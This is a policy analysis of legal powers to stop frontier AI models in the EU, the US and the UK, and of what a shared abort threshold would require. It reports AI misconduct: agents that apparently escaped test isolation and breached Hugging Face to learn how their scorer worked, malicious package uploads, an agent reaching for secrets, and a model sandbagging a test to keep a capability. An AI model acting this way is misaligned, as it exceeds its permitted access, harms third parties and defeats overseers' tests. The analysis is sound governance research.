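METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack a real company.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until a week after it ended, no government could have stopped it in time, and a stop order could at best have prevented a second attack.

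TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software executive, argues that no shutdown power would have prevented two related episodes either. In one, Anthropic's models reached live systems because of a misconfigured test. In the other, a swarm of OpenAI agents apparently uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code. The piece recommends knowing which passwords and network connections an agent can use and being able to revoke them individually.

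That is sensible advice for preventing a first incident. But the RubyGems uploads happened in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If someone had traced them to OpenAI at the time, an authority with the power to halt the testing might have prevented the attack.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when a company's documents are not enough to establish whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific advisory panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or other technical means.

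Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also ends its use by existing customers. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores a request can be fined under Article 101, so in practice a request is close to an order.

Article 93 sets a stricter condition for requiring mitigation than for requiring withdrawal, even though withdrawal is more drastic. The Commission can require mitigation only if an evaluation it has carried out gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, while it can require withdrawal whenever it considers this necessary and appropriate. EU law's general requirement of proportionality would limit this discretion, but a developer can't work out from Article 93 how dangerous its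 model would have to be for the Commission to require its withdrawal.

The Act also has no set terms for letting a model back on the market. Its nearest equivalent is a procedure for avoiding an order. The Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, make any commitments the provider offers legally binding, and close the matter. A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU courts, but the decision stays in force unless a court agrees to suspend it.

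The Commission has held these enforcement powers for only four months. It sent requests for information in August, but no evaluation, restriction or fine for a general-purpose model has become public.

Article 93 is about making a model available on the market, so it gives the Commission no clear power to stop a training run or an internal test. The written commitments in the Code of Practice go further because they also cover development. Signatories, including OpenAI, commit to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and must hold back, restrict or withdraw it as necessary.

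Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which must include measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and a safety margin. This produces something like an abort threshold that covers training, but the company sets the limit and decides whether its model has crossed it. The AI Office sees the framework and the model report, and could treat a careless decision as evidence that the company failed to mitigate a risk.

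The Commission could not have issued an order over the Hugging Face breach in July, because its enforcement powers started on 2 August. If the attack had come a month later, the Commission could have restricted any of the models involved that were already on the European market. It probably couldn't have made OpenAI stop testing an unreleased model, though the Code would have required OpenAI to decide whether the risk of continuing was acceptable.

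Article 93 comes fairly close to a red button for models on the market. Article 55, which sets out providers' continuing duties, contains no such button, as TechRadar notes.

A European authority has already stopped a leading AI product under data protection law. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary ban on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Twelve days later the authority published a list of conditions OpenAI had to meet for the ban to be lifted, such as better privacy notices and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April. The order did not concern dangerous capabilities, and ChatGPT kept running everywhere else.

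### The American export-control directive

In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, and later partly restored access.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign governments, companies and individuals. The main US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a licence for a particular item, destination or customer. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A company with millions of online users cannot easily tell which of them are foreign nationals, so an order to cut off foreign nationals can force it to cut off everyone, at least until it has a reliable way to check.

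The directive shows that a government can halt a frontier model without any law on frontier AI. For the government, export controls have some advantages over a purpose-built law. Officials do not have to show that a model has caused harm or reached a particular level of capability. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies, and wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison. The same features make export controls a poor template for a common threshold, because a developer cannot know in advance what will trigger an order or what will end it.

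Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models. The UK's AISI had resumed its tests by 12 October, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One government's controls can deprive another of the evidence it needs to decide whether a model is dangerous.

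Export controls would have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because such controls restrict who may receive a technology and OpenAI was running the agents itself. An order could have denied the company's foreign staff and customers access to the models, but its American employees could have continued the same tests.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day in the summer of 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced bills that would create an explicit federal power to stop an AI model. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

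The bill, H.R. 9917, would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability. They would need the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order a company to take any of these steps, or another step proportionate to the incident. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it;
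- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the item on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. A loss-of-control scenario requires no harm and, read literally, could include a customer-service agent that gives out unauthorised refunds to close complaints faster. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights. But the trigger is so broad that the requirement for a proportionate response would be almost the only limit on the Secretary's power.

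A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Disobeying an order would cost up to $20 million a day.

Lieu sets no expiry date for an order and no terms for lifting one. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, which makes a restart technically possible. The Secretary would decide whether and when to allow it.

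The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach, because an event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had broken into another company's systems. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were in a structured test throughout.

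The exclusion protects testing, in which testers provoke dangerous behaviour so that developers can fix it. Companies would test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. Limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment would protect testing equally well, and the rules would still cover an attack on a real company.

The other reason is that the bill applies only to companies that make the technology in question available to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI sells models to third parties, but it could argue that a model still under test is a separate technology with no customers or revenue. If a court agreed, the bill would not cover the company for that model, whatever the agents had done.

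The Secretary might be able to close this second gap, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. The bill gives no such power over the definition of an incident, so removing the exclusion for testing would probably take another act of Congress.

The bill also seems better suited to stopping a model's operation than its training, because none of the four technical capabilities it lists is the ability to halt a training run. An order could include other proportionate action, but the company would not have had to prepare for it.

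### The FRONTIER Act

The second bill, Congressman Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), covers more of a company's internal work. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same harm levels: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

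The two bills' harm levels appear to differ by a factor of five in people and ten in dollars, but the bills count different harms. Obernolte's bill counts deaths and serious injuries, while Lieu's counts only deaths. The dollar figure in Obernolte's bill covers only damage to property, which excludes a fall in share prices, while the figure in Lieu's covers economic damage of any kind. A cyberattack that shut a stock exchange for a day might cost far more than $100 million while damaging very little property.

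More importantly, Lieu's figures describe harm that has already happened, while Obernolte's describe harm that might happen. An authority that must wait for ten deaths can be sure the danger is real, but it acts too late for those ten people. One that acts on a forecast can prevent the harm, but it will sometimes stop a model that would have hurt nobody.

Obernolte's bill does not specify how likely the harm must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as foreseeable and material. If analysts put the chance that a model will cause a $2 billion cyberattack this year at 1%, the expected damage is $20 million. One Secretary could call this risk present, foreseeable and material and suspend the model, while another could reasonably decline to.

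In an emergency, the Secretary would normally begin by issuing a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the model stopped for longer, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings.

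If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on 11 March, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on 10 April would lapse on 9 July unless renewed.

During those first weeks the developer could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds. Any other challenge would have to wait for a final order, which judges could review only for legal error or arbitrary decision-making. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never hear an ordinary challenge. But the Secretary could not repeat the provisional order without materially different facts. A 45-day stop is slightly longer than the minimum delay that Anthropic announced in November.

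The bill has much clearer terms for restarting a model than the AI Act or Lieu's bill does. Every order must state the criteria for ending it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The Secretary must lift the order, wholly or partly, once those criteria are met or the imminent risk has gone, and must answer a developer's application within 14 days. Orders can also be partial. For example, one could let 50 vetted researchers keep using a model, or allow its use only with a particular safeguard.

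An order under Obernolte would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, so the company could not escape it by handing the model to a foreign subsidiary. The order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison.

The bill would also limit the government by making Section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls to avoid the hearings and deadlines. But they could still cite a different reason, such as a foreign adversary's access to the technology, so the bill would not necessarily prevent a repeat of the June directive.

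This one fits the Hugging Face breach best of the American powers and proposals. It covers internal use and has no general exclusion for testing. It would count any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours of learning about it. OpenAI would have had to report by about 23 July, compared with 4 August under the 15-day deadline in Lieu's bill.

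Besides the developer's own report, the Secretary could receive warnings from a licensed independent verifier. The largest companies would have to retain one, and it would have 72 hours to report any imminent catastrophic risk it found.

The Secretary would have had difficulty making the finding, because the breach does not appear to have killed anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, and would have needed to argue that continued testing could. Hundreds of agents had escaped isolation and entered a company's live database, which would be decent evidence for that, but OpenAI could have answered that it had since contained them. The bill with the lower harm level may therefore miss this case altogether, while the one with the higher level covers the activity but requires a hard judgement from the Secretary.

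The bill may have a gap for models still in training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone has made available or used. A developer might therefore argue that a model halfway through training does not yet qualify, even though the bill expressly covers development.

### Other American proposals

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before they began training a model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to write down the conditions under which they would carry one out. The bill gave no agency a direct power to order a shutdown, although the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.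 The state's later law has no equivalent shutdown duty.

The US Senate refused to fast-track another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate can usually skip its ordinary procedure only if no member objects, so the refusal is weak evidence of how a majority would vote.

Neither House bill has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, but the legislative process would start over.

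### The United Kingdom

The British proposals are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health and extends them to data centres and IT providers. The bill entered the Commons in November 2025 and moved to the Lords on 17 June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025).

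Labour backbencher Alex Sobel proposed the most direct power to stop AI systems. His amendment would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre used or deployed, in an "AI security or operational emergency".

Sobel tabled this as new clause 12 for the Commons report stage on 16 June, when MPs voted on only three amendments (Vaz, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The clause does not seem to have succeeded, since a Liberal Democrat peer, Lord Clement-Jones, later proposed similar powers in the Lords. He called them a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

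The government rejected the peer's amendment. According to TechRadar, the government said the country could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

Most frontier models run in American data centres, which is a fair objection to relying on a British power to shut models down, but a less convincing reason to have no such power. If an agent running in a data centre in Slough were attacking British hospitals, shutting it down there would help even though the model still existed in Texas. The stronger objection to closing a whole data centre is that it would also cut off every bank, hospital or shop that relied on it.

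The government's own clause, which ministers tabled on 19 October, is about investigating incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.

Accounts of the clause's reach differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. The developer of a model used by a British energy company could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. This would be an unusual market-based rule, because the customer's choice of model would bring the developer within it. A company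 that had published a model's weights might become subject to British law without having sold anything in Britain.

Jack Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, describes a narrower power in *Cyber security*. He says the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Miller also criticises the clause for applying only after an incident. One of his company's agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the defences held, so there was no incident and the company would have had nothing to report.

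Neither account describes a power to order a model stopped, but Part 4 of the bill might supply one. It gives the Secretary of State power to issue directions on national security grounds, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. An amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would describe these as directions for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". If a developer counted as a critical supplier, a minister could perhaps direct it to suspend a model. This inference combines two separate parts of the bill, and ministers have not presented the power this way.

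The Lords added the government's clause, and MPs have since debated it. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, which cites cyberattack figures for November, still described the bill as "upcoming", so it is probably not yet in force.

Miller writes that the Hugging Face breach is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. The new clause might let the government ask OpenAI what had happened in a case like that, if the incident had some connection to Britain, but it would not by itself let the government stop the tests. Lord Tarassenko, who cited the breach, proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, which now relies on developers' consent.

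In October, Narayan, the AI minister, urged developers not to release a system if they "can't adequately control the risks", ITPro reports. With a stop power, the minister could have ordered this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained at the time that the government's plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. The clause tabled a week later partly addresses her complaint, but the company still decides whether to release or run a model.

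### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Reach over internal models | Appeal | Maximum penalty | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 92, 93 and 101 (in force, no known stop) | The Commission finds the measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Little, if the model is not on the market | EU courts; no automatic suspension | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No set terms |
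| US export controls (in force, used in June 2026) | Foreign access to controlled technology | Federal government | Only where foreign nationals have access | Very limited | Fines; up to 20 years in prison | No set terms |
| Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Doubtful before the model reaches third parties | Reconsideration; appeals court in Washington | $20 million a day | No set terms |
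| Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Yes | Hearing; courts once the order is final | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | Criteria stated in the order; lapses after 45 or 90 days unless replaced or renewed |
| UK government clause (bill) | Incident caused by loss of control of an agent | Ministers | Unclear | Unclear | Sanctions | Not a stop power |
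| Sobel's new clause 12 (apparently unsuccessful) | AI security or operational emergency | Secretary of State | Yes, in data centres the bill covers | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |

None of these powers has a limit that a developer could check its model against before training or release, such as a share of hacking exercises completed. Obernolte's bill comes closest. If the Secretary of Commerce has published methods for assessing the risk, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding that supports a final order. A Secretary who published a test and a pass mark would have created most of an abort threshold. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish either, and a provisional order requires no technical assessment.

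## What a common abort threshold would require

Even if the EU, the US and the UK each published a test and a pass mark, a developer could pass in one place and fail in another. A common abort threshold would require the three governments to align their rules, whether closely or very loosely.

### Four degrees of alignment

Identical rules are the closest form of alignment. All three governments would use the same test, limit and response, so a model that had to be stopped in one place would have to be stopped in all three. But all three governments would also have to agree to any change, which is a serious drawback when new models can make a test obsolete within a year.

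A shared minimum, or floor, lets each government be stricter than the agreed rule but not laxer. If the floor required stopping any model that completes half of a set of hacking exercises, the UK could set its threshold at 40%, but the US could not set its threshold at 60%. A ceiling limits how strict a government may be.

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test or decision as its own, even if their rules differ. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of proposals from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), suggests "adequacy decisions" for AI. A model that one country had declared low-risk could enter another country's market without further procedures, provided the first country's AI law was good enough. Governments would have to agree separately to recognise each other's stops as well as clearances, and developers have much less reason to ask for that. Recognising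 only clearances could make arbitrage easier, because a developer would take its model to the most lenient institute whose clearances were accepted.

The loosest form is a shared vocabulary. Governments would mean the same thing by "incident" or "loss of control" but respond however they liked.

How closely governments should align their thresholds depends partly on whether setting a threshold is a technical or a political decision. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a paper about the British and American institutes that test frontier models, Thurnherr (2025) treats the choice of a risk threshold as a political decision that each jurisdiction might rightly make for itself. She thinks jurisdictions should use shared evidence to judge the likelihood and consequences of a risk. A developer would then face several limits on the same scale, and could at least work out which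 government would stop its model first.

CFG went further before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, urging governments to adopt interim international thresholds for abilities such as self-replication, rewriting a model's own code and helping with biological synthesis, combined with a cap on training compute. It pointed out that food and radiology regulators have also set limits by expert consensus when data were scarce.

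### Floors and ceilings in the US

Americans are already debating how far federal law should override state AI rules. Congress can preempt, or override, state law by setting either a minimum standard that states may exceed (a floor) or a maximum that they may not (a ceiling).

The Trump administration first tried to remove state rules without a statute. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one set no safety standard for developers, so a successful lawsuit would have removed a state rule without replacing it.

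Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Its original Section 9 would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at closely related existing state laws, and gives those of California, New York and Illinois as examples. The three areas do not include a power to stop a model, so a state might still have been able to create one.

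The sponsors argue for a ceiling because developers need one clear standard instead of fifty. Critics had already attacked the preemption in the June draft that the bill grew from. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption of state laws was so sweeping.

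On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published an outline that turns the ceiling into a floor. The federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who sponsors the rival shutdown bill, has also said he would reject a federal ceiling. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and it's unclear whether Obernolte supports the new version.

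A floor works only if someone can tell which of two rules is stricter, which can be hard when each is stricter for some companies. California's heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would instead cover those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million of such spending would have the heavier duties only in California. If it had $300 million in annual revenue and $2 billion of spending, it would have them only under the federal bill.

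Abort thresholds would be even harder to compare. Suppose a federal rule stops models that complete 50% of one set of hacking exercises, while a state rule stops those that complete 40% of another set. If the state's exercises are much more difficult, its rule is laxer despite the lower percentage. Governments therefore cannot agree on a minimum limit without also agreeing on a test, or at least on a way to convert scores between tests.

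### Which hazard to start with

At the Paris summit, AISI and the OECD's AI unit brought developers, safety researchers and the EU AI Office together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. Participants pointed out that developers' frameworks often set capability thresholds for the same hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human control. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they also warned against applying the same standard to every hazard, because cybercrime is an established problem while the risks of autonomy are newer and less understood.

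Governments agree less than the companies do about which hazards to cover. The US federal benchmark for frontier models covers only cyber capability, whereas the EU's Code of Practice also covers biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cyberattacks are the obvious hazard to start with, since governments in all three jurisdictions already take an interest in them. They are also the easiest to test, because it is clear whether an agent has got into the target computer.

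Biological tests take longer, since the most convincing ones have volunteers work in a laboratory on a harmless substitute for the pathogen. Loss of control is the hardest of the three to test because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model may be able to copy its weights to another computer but never do so while testers are watching.

Some participants in Paris shared the Frontier Model Forum's doubts about aviation-style risk limits for a technology as new as frontier AI. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. That is a reasonable answer on novelty, but a reactor has one main purpose, and its designers can list most of the ways it might fail. Starting with a capability limit for one hazard seems more realistic.

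### The test and the effort behind it

The main forum for making tests comparable is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to UK AISI (2026). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed the new name in San Diego in December 2025 and that the network's mandate changed with it.

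The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run at least three joint tests. In a November 2024 pilot, it tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and its members compared how differences in method affected the results. A second exercise, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. According to UK AISI, it aimed to work towards common best practices for testing agents.

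This is useful groundwork, but the exercises covered how to test models and did not decide whether any model was safe enough to release. The US is also missing from the published participant lists for both 2025 exercises, although its institute, CAISI, hosted other members in San Diego that December. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations and added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

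Scores from the same exercises may not be comparable, because they also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Testers can give the model better tools, more time or more detailed instructions, or test a version without safeguards. For example, a model might complete 20% of a set of hacking exercises with a basic set-up and 55% after engineers have spent a month building tools for it. It would cross an abort threshold of 50% only in the second test.

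A common threshold would have to set a minimum testing effort, such as the computing budget for each attempt and the weeks engineers spend on tools. It would also have to specify whose abilities the testers are imitating, because imitating a teenage amateur requires less elicitation than imitating a state hacking unit.

Even a thorough test may understate what a model can do. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so a score from March may be too low by September. Testers can partly allow for this by setting the limit below the level they consider dangerous, or by repeating the test when better tools appear.

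A model that sandbags without instruction from its developer is harder to allow for. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documentation stating that any model scoring above 50% would have its arithmetic ability removed. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when a high score had no such consequence. The experiment is old and made the consequence unusually obvious. But a legal abort threshold would be public, so later models could similarly learn the test's purpose and pass mark from their training data.

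A model can also behave differently if it recognises a test without being told. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently in large part to find out how their test's scorer worked.

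A common rule should therefore treat the measured score as the least a model can do, though none of this shows that current models routinely hide dangerous abilities. The same concern is a reason for institutes to keep the exercises secret and publish only the type of task and the limit.

### Ten attempts at one task

Two institutes can also reach different verdicts by chance, even when they run the same test with the same effort. Suppose each lets the same model attempt one hacking task ten times, and the rule is to stop any model that succeeds in more than half of its attempts. If one institute sees 3 successes and the other sees 6, the first lets the model continue and the second stops it.

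A 95% confidence interval shows how much these results can tell us about the model's true success rate. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests. For a small number of attempts, a suitable formula is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, and both include the 50% limit, so neither institute has shown which side of the limit the model is on.

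Two institutes testing the same model would often reach opposite verdicts. If the model's true success rate were 45%, each institute would see six or more successes about 26% of the time, so the two would disagree in about 39% of cases (2 × 0.26 × 0.74).

Governments could reduce these disagreements by deciding in advance who bears the uncertainty:

| Result | 95% interval | Stop if the score is above 50% | Stop only if the whole interval is above 50% | Stop unless the whole interval is below 50% |
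|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | Stop | Continue | Stop |

Each of the two rules that use the whole interval gives both institutes the same answer, but the two rules give opposite answers. If the authority has to prove danger, it can stop the model only if the model succeeds at least nine times in ten. If the developer has to prove safety, the model may continue only if it succeeds at most once. For any result from two to eight successes, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Two governments could therefore agree on the test and the 50% limit and still have very different rules.

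More attempts would narrow the intervals. With 30 successes in 100, the interval runs from 22% to 40%, and with 60 in 100, it runs from 50% to 69%. If two institutes got those results, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and they should look for a difference in their tools or instructions. But a hundred attempts at a task that takes an agent several days can be expensive.

The rule would also have to specify whether a model's reliability matters. A hacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a chance above 99.9%, so the two institutes' results mean almost the same thing for a patient attacker. Reliability matters more when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or ruins expensive materials.

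### What institutes could tell each other

To compare results, institutes have to share them, along with the methods behind them. Thurnherr's proposal for the UK and US institutes starts by asking whether sharing something would build trust, capacity or consensus. It then asks whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security, and whether the information is commercially sensitive. She sorts the answers into three tiers:

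- "No brainers", to share by default: evaluation standards, standards for risk management, testing software and definitions of incidents.
- A "gray area", to decide case by case: detailed evaluation methods, forecasts of capabilities and test results shared after a model's release.
- "High trust" information, to keep from the wider network by default: access to unreleased models, results shared before release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies and secrets such as model weights.

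Thurnherr argues that agreement on standards would make a race to the bottom less likely. But her information-sharing tiers would need some changes to support a common abort threshold. She treats detailed methods as a grey area because they can include ways to draw out dangerous abilities, yet two institutes' scores are comparable only if they elicit abilities in the same way. A threshold for release also requires authorities to see results before release, and she would not share those results with the whole network by default.

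Thurnherr allows for bilateral sharing with trusted allies. The institutes could also share much less than a full report, for instance only that a model had exceeded the agreed limit on an agreed test. Other governments could act on that without learning how to repeat the result, but they would be relying entirely on the institute that ran the test. Thurnherr expects her tiers to need frequent revision. Her concern about losing companies' trust, for example, would matter less if the institutes could compel companies to cooperate.

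### Deciding when to involve other governments

Two governments can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what to do. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, independent verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Another country might base its rule only on the risk. A model that could help design both vaccines and pathogens might be acceptable to one authority and not to the other. The Paris discussions did not settle this, and the OECD listed what to do when a model crosses a threshold as an open question.

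The most detailed proposal for a common decision procedure covers incidents rather than tests. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a government should involve other countries. It presents a flowchart of eight criteria, based on a review of California's law, the AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice and the incident rules of industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. The researchers tested the flowchart on ten documented incidents and some invented variations.

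An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the system is in scope. Gomez and colleagues exclude no field, not even military AI. Three kinds of event go straight to international escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of the weights of a seriously dangerous model; and a developer losing all confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system.

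For other incidents, the assessor checks whether the incident is part of a pattern, whether the harm is severe, whether containing it needs action abroad, and whether irreversible harm in one country would affect others. If none of these justifies escalation, a near miss can still lead to an alert, which warns other governments and developers without starting a full response. The assessor discards the remaining incidents.

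Gomez and colleagues published this framework in April 2026, so they could not have designed it around the July breach of Hugging Face, which makes the breach a reasonable test. AI plainly caused the breach, and the framework, unlike Lieu's bill, has no exemption for testing. While the agents were active, OpenAI did not know that its own system was responsible, so it arguably had no confirmed ability to stop it. That would justify immediate escalation. The case for immediate escalation was weaker by the time OpenAI made the connection. But the earlier attack on RubyGems suggested a pattern, and other developers may have relied on similar isolation controls, so the framework would probably have led to at least an alert.

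In their tests, Gomez and colleagues found three common weaknesses in reporting rules. Rules that require confirmed harm can miss the theft of a model's weights, because the developer cannot see what the thief does next. Rules that apply to each incident separately can miss harm that accumulates, such as large-scale manipulation. And legal categories such as an infringement of fundamental rights are hard to apply quickly, so the researchers recommend agreeing on measurable proxies beforehand. Because the new framework's designers ran the tests themselves, the findings are more convincing as criticism of existing rules than as proof that the framework works.

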